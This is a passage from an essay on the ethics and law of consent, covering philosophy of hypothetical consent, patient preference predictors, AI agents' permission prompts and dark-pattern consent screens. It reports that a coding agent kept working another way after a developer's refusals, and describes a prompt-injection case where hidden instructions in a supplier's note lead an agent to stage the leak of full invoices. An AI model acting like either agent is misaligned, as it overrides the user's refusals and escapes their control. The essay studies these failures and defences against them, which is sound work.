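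Klenk's definition requires only an aim and indifference, and he allows that a manipulator's indifference may be unconscious. Engineers could test for indifference by comparing users whose phones are nearly full, who have a good reason to accept a backup, with users who have no such reason. If the assistant sends both groups the same evening compliment because it works equally well, it is choosing its method without regard to their reasons. But an assistant rewarded only for getting users to agree might also give accurate reasons, only because they work, and would drop them if they stopped working. It would still be indifferent in Klenk's sense, though a user who agreed because of those reasons would have validly consented.

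So we need to know both how the system selects its methods and what made this user agree. She usually can't find out how it selects them, and may not be sure what made her agree. The presumption in *Etridge* suggests a solution. If a person relies on an assistant for advice about her affairs, and the assistant obtains a permission from her that is hard to explain by her own interests, the operator should have to show that she gave it freely. The operator has the records of what the assistant said, when it said it and what it was trained to achieve.

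## Consent that was never given

A company that can't show that a user agreed freely may fall back on other claims. It may say that she never objected, that she would have agreed if it had asked, or that she is happy with the result. Claims like these appeal to four substitutes for an explicit yes:

- *Tacit consent* is consent that a person gives by silence, inaction or ordinary conduct, where people understand this as a sign of permission. In an example of A. John Simmons's, a chairman announces that a board meeting will move to Tuesday and asks for objections. The members stay silent, and so agree.
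- *Hypothetical consent* is consent that a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion if she were awake.
- *Presumed consent* means treating a person as consenting unless they have objected. In Austria, surgeons may take organs from someone who died without registering an objection.
- *After-the-fact consent* is approval that a person gives once the act is over. A man breaks a neighbour's window to turn off a burst pipe, and she thanks him when she gets home.

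Tacit consent, where it exists, is real consent, because the board members use their silence to agree. In the other three cases, the person may not have given any permission before someone acts.

### Locke and Hume on staying in a country

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that governments need the consent of the people they rule. Few people swear allegiance, so he relied on tacit consent. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has agreed to obey its laws while there.

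David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. To say that the peasant consents to his government by staying, Hume thought, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

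On Simmons's account, the board members' silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, they know how and when to object, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. The man on the ship has no safe way to object, and Locke's traveller may not realise that using a road is taken as consent. The same problem arises when a website treats continued reading as acceptance of its terms and visitors miss the notice.

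### Dworkin's objection and Enoch's reply

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that just principles are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody made him an offer. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have accepted that price on Monday. The objection applies equally to consent, which changes people's duties only if someone actually gives it.

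Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adds a second objection before answering both. Applied to the unconscious patient, it runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
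4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument but rejects the fifth. Different molecular structures can make a substance soluble, yet its solubility may explain its behavior in a cell better than its structure does. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, what matters is that she would agree, whatever her reason.

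To answer Dworkin, Enoch asks why we want actual consent. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because it can't do what she wants water for. But he thinks we want consent for two reasons, both called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over certain matters. *Non-alienation* is living by commitments that are one's own.

Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a case in which his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, the decision is his, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments. It doesn't matter what he would have decided under better conditions.

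Enoch illustrates non-alienation with two unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they were awake. But the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, while the other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist would be an assault on her self. He doesn't claim that avoiding that assault always outweighs saving her life.

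Hypothetical consent can therefore stand in for actual consent when the concern is non-alienation, but not when it is sovereignty. Enoch concludes that if someone refuses sex, it is impermissible even if they would have consented under other conditions. Enoch also concludes that hypothetical consent can't justify a government's authority, since a dictatorship that happened to follow everyone's deepest values would still be a dictatorship.

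This reply is persuasive partly because Enoch concedes so much to Dworkin. Still, it may be that only the patient's commitments matter, and that asking what she would say is just a way to discover them. Enoch answers that the two ideas are so close that he hardly minds which is right.

### What justifies treating an unconscious patient

Doctors who give blood to an unconscious patient could justify it by her predicted consent, her welfare or the impossibility of asking her. Usually all three are present, so we have to vary them one at a time to see which ones matter.

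| Case | Would the patient agree? | Does the patient benefit? | Can doctors ask in time? | May they go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient needing blood | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient whose wishes nobody knows | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient afraid of needles | No | Yes | No | Yes, according to Enoch |
| Committed Christian Scientist | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Drowsy patient whom they can easily wake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after asking |
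| Extra blood sample for research | Yes | No | No | Probably not |

The doctors' reason to act is the patient's welfare, and that is enough when they know nothing about what she wants. The fact that they can't ask her doesn't justify acting by itself, but it means they aren't taking a decision away from someone who could make it. Predicting that she would consent adds little to their justification, but predicting that she would refuse can matter a great deal if her refusal would come from commitments like the Christian Scientist's.

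Two Canadian cases fit this analysis. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in the woman's womb and sterilised her because another pregnancy could be dangerous. He was liable because he could have waited and asked her. In *Malette v Shulman* (1990), a doctor transfused an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him, although he may well have saved her life. He didn't need to predict what she would choose, because she had already refused on the card.

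### Silence and organ donation

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine choosing whether to be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 percent stayed donors. When they had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed.

The last figure suggests most people are willing to donate, so presuming consent would be right about most of them. But the gap of 40 percentage points between the two defaults means many people's answers depended on how the form was set up. Not opting out is therefore weak evidence that someone decided anything.

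Actual donation depends on much besides the default. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 17 opt-out countries with 18 opt-in countries. The opt-out countries had 20.3 deceased donors per million people and the opt-in countries 15.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The opt-out countries had fewer living donors, 4.8 per million against 15.7. Because opt-out and opt-in countries differ in many other ways, Dallacker and colleagues (2024) instead followed five countries that had switched to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They found no increase in donation from the switch itself. One possible reason is that staff in many opt-out systems, including the Welsh one, still consult families, who can in practice prevent a donation.

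Ben Saunders, who supports opt-out organ donation, points out that consent is something people do, so a government can't create it by presuming it. Silence could still be tacit consent under Simmons's conditions. Someone who knows the rule and chooses not to opt out, when they could do so online in a few minutes, has plausibly agreed. But the register doesn't distinguish that person from someone who has never heard of the rule and so hasn't agreed. A government might still defend taking the second person's organs because they save lives, or because the dead have weaker claims than the living, but it would then be arguing that it doesn't need consent.

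### Gratitude that the act produced

Renzo's argument about withdrawal also implies that nobody can give consent retroactively. A patient who approves of an operation afterwards may still forgive the surgeon or give up a claim to compensation, and her approval may be evidence that he judged her values correctly.

Suppose a clinic puts a device in a man's brain without asking him. The device relieves his mild gloom and also makes him approve of whatever the clinic has done, so he wakes up grateful. If his gratitude made the operation permissible, the clinic could make anything permissible by causing its patients to approve of it. His gratitude also isn't good evidence of what he valued before the operation, because he would feel it whatever his values had been.

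A harder case is a woman with severe anorexia whose doctors feed her against her will, and who thanks them a year later. The treatment produced her gratitude too, but by restoring her ability to weigh her own reasons. She could have condemned what the doctors did, so her thanks are some evidence that they served her values, but thanking them later isn't the same as having given permission. Whether the doctors acted rightly depends on the danger she was in and whether she could decide for herself at the time.

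The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments even when highly reliable algorithms predict that they would be glad to have had them. A doctor who treated a patient on the basis of such a prediction would be overriding an actual refusal in favor of approval that might exist only because of the treatment.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

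When patients can't decide for themselves, relatives often decide for them by substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should follow that decision. Relatives get the factual question wrong in about a third of cases.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using survey data about similar people to predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, a large language model that would be further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and other data. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they have not yet completed a detailed prototype.

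In the closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6 percent of the time and predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did. The models predicted the answer to a single yes-or-no question about an imagined emergency, so the result is little evidence about harder choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that language models can predict average patient choices with about 70 percent accuracy, but that it is still unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ.

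Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, but Earp and colleagues treat it as plain accuracy when they suggest that 85 percent would be much better than most relatives achieve. If people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, the simulations would match 68 percent of the answers (0.85 × 80), which is about how well relatives do.

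*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against using a model to predict a patient's wishes from her messages. If the messages reveal what she wanted, her family and doctors should read them and consider when, to whom and how seriously she wrote them. If the messages don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people and present the result as hers. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word. These two cases may not cover every possibility, since a model could combine many weak clues to infer a preference that no single message reveals. But relatives can assess a dated email much more easily than a model's reasons for its answer.

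Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, objects that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. The objection is correct about sovereignty, because a patient whose doctors happen to guess the treatment she wanted has not decided anything. Annoni would justify predictors by other goods, such as relieving a patient's relatives and honouring her unique identity, which is close to Enoch's non-alienation.

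If non-alienation is the aim, a predictor should predict the patient's commitments, which may differ from the choice she would make. Earp and colleagues agree, and would not rule out an intravenous drug merely because a patient's morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. But accuracy studies usually compare predictions with the choices people say they would make. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who, if awake, would give in to the fear of death and accept blood. A model that predicted he would accept it would be right about his choice even though that choice conflicts with his commitments. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do for him.

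Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that avoids much of this difficulty. The model would draft an advance directive while the person could still correct and approve it, so her approval would be an actual decision.

### A 99 percent prediction when the person can answer

Suppose a patient is awake, and a model that is right 99 percent of the time predicts that she will agree to have a cyst removed. The surgical robot with a penalty of 100 operates when it is more than 90 percent sure that it has permission, which requires that she has already consented. The prediction doesn't meet that threshold because it only covers what she would say if asked. Nobody has asked her, so the chance that consent is missing is 100 percent, and cutting scores −90.

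Predicting more accurately whether someone would consent doesn't remove the need to ask. Japa Pallikkathayil describes a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone who took it without asking. He would still object even if the person who took it had correctly predicted that he would say yes. Asking also gives people a chance to set conditions, raise questions or discover what they think. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine changed at least one stated preference over five rounds of scenarios.

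If a company with 10 million users acted on such predictions instead of asking, it would assume consent from about 100,000 people who would have refused. They would probably include many people with unusual commitments, whose answers a model trained mostly on data from other people is likely to predict wrongly.

In some everyday cases, people seem to be allowed to act on consent they have only predicted. Dougherty suggested to Enoch that someone may gently touch a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, since he would presumably agree. But the passenger can't be asked until he is awake, and little is at stake. Close friends who take chips from each other's plates could ask first, but they usually have a standing permission from years of doing so. Predicting that a friend would agree can help someone judge whether that permission exists, but it doesn't create the permission.

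### When an AI assistant clicks "I agree"

People can authorize someone else to answer requests for consent on their behalf, as a homeowner does when she appoints a letting agent. Suppose Hana tells an AI assistant to book a hotel, and the booking site asks it to click "I agree". If she has authorized the assistant to accept terms like these, the click carries out her decision and can count as her consent. If the assistant clicks only because it predicts that she would agree, the site has at most her hypothetical consent.

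The law may hold Hana to the booking either way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, allows automated systems to form contracts even if no person reviews what they do. That helps decide whether she owes the hotel money, but not whether she has permitted everything in the terms.

A user who tells an AI assistant to book a room plausibly authorizes it to accept terms that any booking needs, such as an ordinary cancellation fee. She doesn't authorize it to let the site sell her location history. For permissions that go beyond the task, she would have to specify which kinds of data it may share or how much money it may spend, who may receive the data or money, and how long the permission lasts. She can't authorize it to share private messages her friends sent her if she has no right to share them herself.

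The authorization must also be valid. Hana has to understand that the assistant will accept terms in her name, and roughly what kinds. She doesn't have to read each one, since she delegates largely so that the assistant will read them for her. But she can reasonably accept responsibility for terms she hasn't seen only if the assistant reads them competently and stops to ask her about anything she wouldn't expect. She also needs a record of what it has accepted, or she won't know what to withdraw.

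An assistant with a conflict of interest needs separate permission to act. If one company runs both the assistant and the booking site, the company is in effect asking itself for access to Hana's data. A human agent normally can't act for both sides of a deal unless both sides know and agree. Hana's general instruction to "handle the paperwork" shouldn't count as her agreement to the assistant doing so.

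Some decisions probably cannot be delegated at all. On Enoch's account, sovereignty matters so much in sex that each person must have the final say, so an assistant could not consent for Hana even if it knew her perfectly. A person may appoint a proxy to make medical decisions if she loses capacity, but a surgeon should still ask her while she can answer.

If the assistant exceeds its authority, the site is like the surgeon in Bolinger's example whose patient never signed the form. The site may be blameless if it had no reason for doubt, but it still lacks Hana's permission and should stop using her data once it finds out. If the assistant stays within its authority but chooses badly, Hana has consented, and any complaint she has is against the company that provides the assistant.

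## Repeated requests and approval without attention

An assistant that stops to ask Hana about unusual terms protects her only if she pays attention when it asks. People tend to pay less attention the more often they have to answer such questions, a decline known as consent fatigue. Websites caused consent fatigue long before AI agents began asking for permission.

### Privacy policies that nobody has time to read

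American privacy law relies heavily on notice-and-choice, the rule that a company may use people's data if it tells them how in a privacy policy and they agree. This looks like ordinary informed consent.

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, an average policy on popular websites had about 2,500 words and took 10 minutes to read, and the average American visited about 1,462 websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year, which is 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor valued this time at about $781 billion for the whole country, not counting the time to compare different sites' policies.

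Dougherty argues that people are responsible for ignoring reasonably short terms, and a ten-minute policy may be short enough. But nobody can be expected to read 1,462 such policies a year, so skipping a particular one is no sign that a person accepts whatever it contains.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested how closely people read terms of service by inviting 543 undergraduates to join a made-up social network called NameDrop. Its terms said that users would pay with their first-born child and that the company would share their data with the National Security Agency and employers. Some 98 percent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 percent agreed to the terms. A few may have noticed the clause about children and agreed anyway, since no court would enforce it. But the students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, long enough to read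 only about 200 words.

Shorter notices may not solve the problem. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* describes an experiment in which the whole disclosure consisted of the words "high privacy" or "low privacy". People were willing to pay significant sums for privacy when they had the chance, but the paper concludes that a policy of better notice would be hard to carry out.

The law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that individual choice can't manage harms that build up from many separate disclosures. Suppose a woman lets a pharmacy record which vitamins she buys and lets a map app record which clinics she visits. Each decision is sensible by itself, but someone who later combines the two records could work out that she is pregnant. The companies may not have planned this, so she could not have considered it even if she had read both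 privacy policies in full. Agreeing to each record also doesn't amount to agreeing to their combination, which nobody asked her about.

### Agents that ask before they act

AI agents can make a year's worth of such requests in a few days of work. In a permission prompt, an agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products used such prompts. A single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of them.

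Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. The high approval rate for commands doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe.

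Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands regardless of session length.

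Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and developers protecting their own files would probably do better. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Still, the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on, when they had little reason to be tired.

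Independent research supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by wiping a drive or leaking a password. In 105 of them, the harm happened partly because user review failed. In 80, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, so the reports show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

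For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The survey answers are self-reported, so respondents may be less careful than they say.

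Even a careful reader can miss a problem that no single prompt reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. This is Solove's problem again, but here the separate pieces are all part of one task.

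Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests of this sort, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Others saw the user's original instruction, the steps that led to the request and a sentence stating its combined effect, and they approved 24 percent. They also took about twice as long and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Volunteers who got the same facts as a chronological log approved 32.5 percent of the unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The difference between 32.5 and 24 percent could be due to chance.

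### What an inattentive click permits

Suppose Hana has approved 60 harmless commands in a row. She approves the next one without reading it, and it deletes her photographs.

If consent is a state of mind, she has at most decided to let the agent carry on with its routine work, which doesn't include deleting her photographs. On Bolinger's view, her click could count as consent whatever she was thinking, but the company would have to heed any evidence that it was a mistake. The company has that evidence if its own tests show that people approve most dangerous commands. So on either view, the company can't rely on her click for the deletion, though it probably can for the 60 harmless commands.

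Hana's clicks are also poor evidence of what she would permit in future. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals and then answer similar requests on the user's behalf. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system trained on Hana's clicks could learn that she is willing to have her files deleted.

### Blocking danger and checking authorization

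A permission prompt is supposed to stop harmful actions and let the user decide what the agent may do. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an automated check can stop harmful actions better than most users can. The check missed only six of the 143 dangerous commands that testers caught. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

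Whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorized it are separate questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. At one point the agent was about to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless but not part of the task the user had given it. A check for danger alone would have allowed the call. Conversely, deleting a company's old database is dangerous but may be what the user wants.

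Auto mode is also meant to check authorization. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second AI model reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then decides which actions to block. It isn't shown the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. Anthropic says it has not found a fix to the model's instructions whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

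Wang and colleagues argue that a user's intent can only come from the user. Her instructions often leave out what she cares about, and even a perfect model can't recover information she never gave. They are right that a check can't create a permission. It can only compare an action with what she has already permitted, or use authority she has given it to approve actions for her.

It is less clear that she has given the check that authority now that auto mode is the default. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching it on for new sessions on its individual and team plans, with a notice to users who had not set a preference. A user who read the notice and kept the setting has plausibly authorized the check to approve routine steps, while one who dismissed the notice unread has authorized only what her instructions cover. But that second user was probably not reading the old prompts either,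 so replacing them takes away little real control.

### Plans, standing rules and irreversible actions

There are many proposals for giving users that control with fewer interruptions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 of them, compared them with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

One option is to have users approve a plan. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people think about plans, but they may reject one because they dislike the design, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. A plan also can't list every command, because an agent chooses many of them as it works. The main advantage of a plan is that it states what the user is permitting, so an automated check has something definite to enforce. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which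 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. A long task could therefore have several short plans.

Users could also write standing rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. An AI agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. The second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

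| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest out-of-task actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people who decided on every action. Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so very little was decided automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked the two unwanted actions and no useful ones, only 10 of 35 people chose it.

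Some of these approvals may have been good consent. A traveller who had not thought of insurance can decide to buy it when an agent suggests it. But people also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Some may have changed their minds, and no real money or data was at stake. Still, this result is a reason to think that a "never" rule protects people better than planning to say no when asked.

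Rules that people write to avoid interruptions can be far too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones while it is on.

Refusals can be too narrow. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. A user should be able to refuse a whole approach, such as anything that needs her password, as well as a single step, such as reading one password file.

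A third option is to let the agent work freely and ask only about what the user can't undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until she accepts them. While the agent works, it interrupts her only about sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were held for the user's review. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how carefully a busy user would read the final list of changes.

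Being able to undo an action doesn't by itself make it permissible, since nobody can consent retroactively. An agent that rearranges someone's files without permission has still interfered with them, even if it puts everything back. YoloFS largely avoids this problem because it doesn't change the real files until the user approves.

This works for files, but an agent can't take back a payment or an email it has sent, so it has to ask first. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but reading can also have irreversible effects. If an agent leaks a password it has read, the leak can't be undone.

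Asking less often is unlikely to be enough. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts were no better at refusing out-of-task actions than people who saw 18. The remaining prompts also have to tell users what they need to know. When Hana's agent asks to email a file, it should remind her what she said it could send, and tell her what the file contains and who will receive it.

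## Consent screens designed to obtain a yes

Nobody designs an ordinary permission prompt to make Hana say yes. Companies that profit from agreement have a reason to design their requests that way, and many use dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Five patterns are common when companies ask for consent:

- *Hidden refusal.* The first page offers "Accept all" and "More options", and the visitor can refuse only on a later page.
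- *Preselection.* The company ticks the box in advance, as the hospital did for Farah, so a person who does nothing appears to agree.
- *Repeated asking.* A request returns after every refusal. One yes ends the requests, but a no only postpones the next one.
- *Shaming.* The company words the refusal so that choosing it feels foolish. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), gives the example of a mailing list that people can leave only by clicking "I don't like good deals".
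- *Obstructed cancellation.* Joining takes one click and leaving takes many, so people who have changed their minds go on paying.

Few of these patterns involve an outright lie. They mostly work by making a no cost more time, attention or embarrassment than a yes.

Consent screens became familiar in Europe after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, as more websites began asking visitors to accept cookies, small files that a site stores in a browser, often to track people for advertising. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined the consent notices of 300 news outlets by hand. They found dark patterns in 297, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023).

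### Experiments on cookie notices and subscriptions

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected the consent notices that 680 popular British websites had bought from five large suppliers. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law. The researchers then used a browser plug-in to show 40 volunteers eight common designs. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the rest of the page with the notice had no effect on consent.

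In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In the first, visitors were most likely to respond to a notice at the lower left of the screen, mainly because of what it covered. In the second, 36,530 visitors saw notices that offered different numbers of choices, some with options highlighted or ticked in advance. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, fewer than 0.1 percent allowed cookies for every purpose. Nouwens and colleagues, summarising the same work, put acceptance at 0.16 percent without preselection and 83.55 percent with it. The two papers presumably count slightly different things, since their figures without preselection don't match.

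We can't tell from either extreme how many visitors wanted to be tracked, because someone who leaves a box unticked may be paying no more attention than someone who leaves a pre-ticked box alone. But if an inattentive yes counted, the person would give up some rights that an inattentive refusal preserves. That is a good reason to make "no" the default even when nobody knows what people want.

In a follow-up survey of just over 100 visitors by Utz and colleagues, respondents commonly said they had consented because they assumed the site would not open otherwise. The notice had not told them that they could refuse and still use the site.

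Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well such designs can sell people something they don't want. They recruited a large sample of American adults for what looked like a survey about privacy. At the end, participants read that the researchers had enrolled them in an identity-theft protection plan, which they would have to pay for unless they declined. The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended and an extra step to decline. A third group saw aggressive ones, including screens of information they couldn't skip and a confusingly worded final question. Nobody paid, but participants believed their money was at stake.

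In the control group, 11.3 percent of people kept the plan, compared with 25.8 percent in the mild group and 41.9 percent in the aggressive group. The price made little difference, and the most effective patterns were hidden information, trick questions and obstruction, according to a summary of the study on the website Deceptive Patterns. The mild version also provoked less anger than the aggressive one. A company that wants to avoid a backlash can therefore use mild patterns to more than double its sign-ups, and a lack of complaints is poor evidence that its customers consented.

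If the control group shows what people would choose on a plain screen, the design accounts for 14.5 percentage points of the mild group's 25.8 percent acceptance rate, or 56 percent of its acceptances. In the aggressive group, it accounts for 73 percent. Nobody can tell which individuals would have accepted anyway, which is an argument for treating every acceptance on a screen designed to obtain a yes as invalid. People who wanted the plan lose little, because the company can ask them again on a plain screen.

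### Laws that say a steered yes is not consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the company to be able to show that the person consented and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. It also requires courts to scrutinize closely any service that demands consent to data use it doesn't need.

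The EU's Court of Justice applied the definition in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The court held that leaving the tick in place is not consent, since it is practically impossible to know whether the user noticed the box. This settles Farah's case in European law, because the hospital has to prove that she consented, and the tick doesn't prove that even if she noticed it and chose to leave it there.

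Some websites send advertisers a signal of consent before the visitor has made a choice, which makes their record of consent false. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos that found this on 12.3 percent of 1,426 sites.

Under California's privacy statute, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition requires that designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate users, whereas the state's regulations treat intent as relevant but not decisive. The regulations also require the path to the more private option to be no longer or harder than the path to the less private one. The main weakness is that Californian companies may sell most personal data until a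 person objects, so they often don't need consent. They do need it to resume selling after an objection, and must wait at least 12 months before asking.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not apply to other services, or to practices that the GDPR or the EU's general law on unfair selling already covers. It also has no rule for what happens to agreements obtained through a forbidden design.

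| Law | What happens to the yes | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No valid consent, so the company needs another legal basis for using the data | The company must show that the person consented |
| California's privacy statute | Does not count as consent | The agency must show that the design had the forbidden effect |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not specified | The regulator must show that the platform's design broke the rule |
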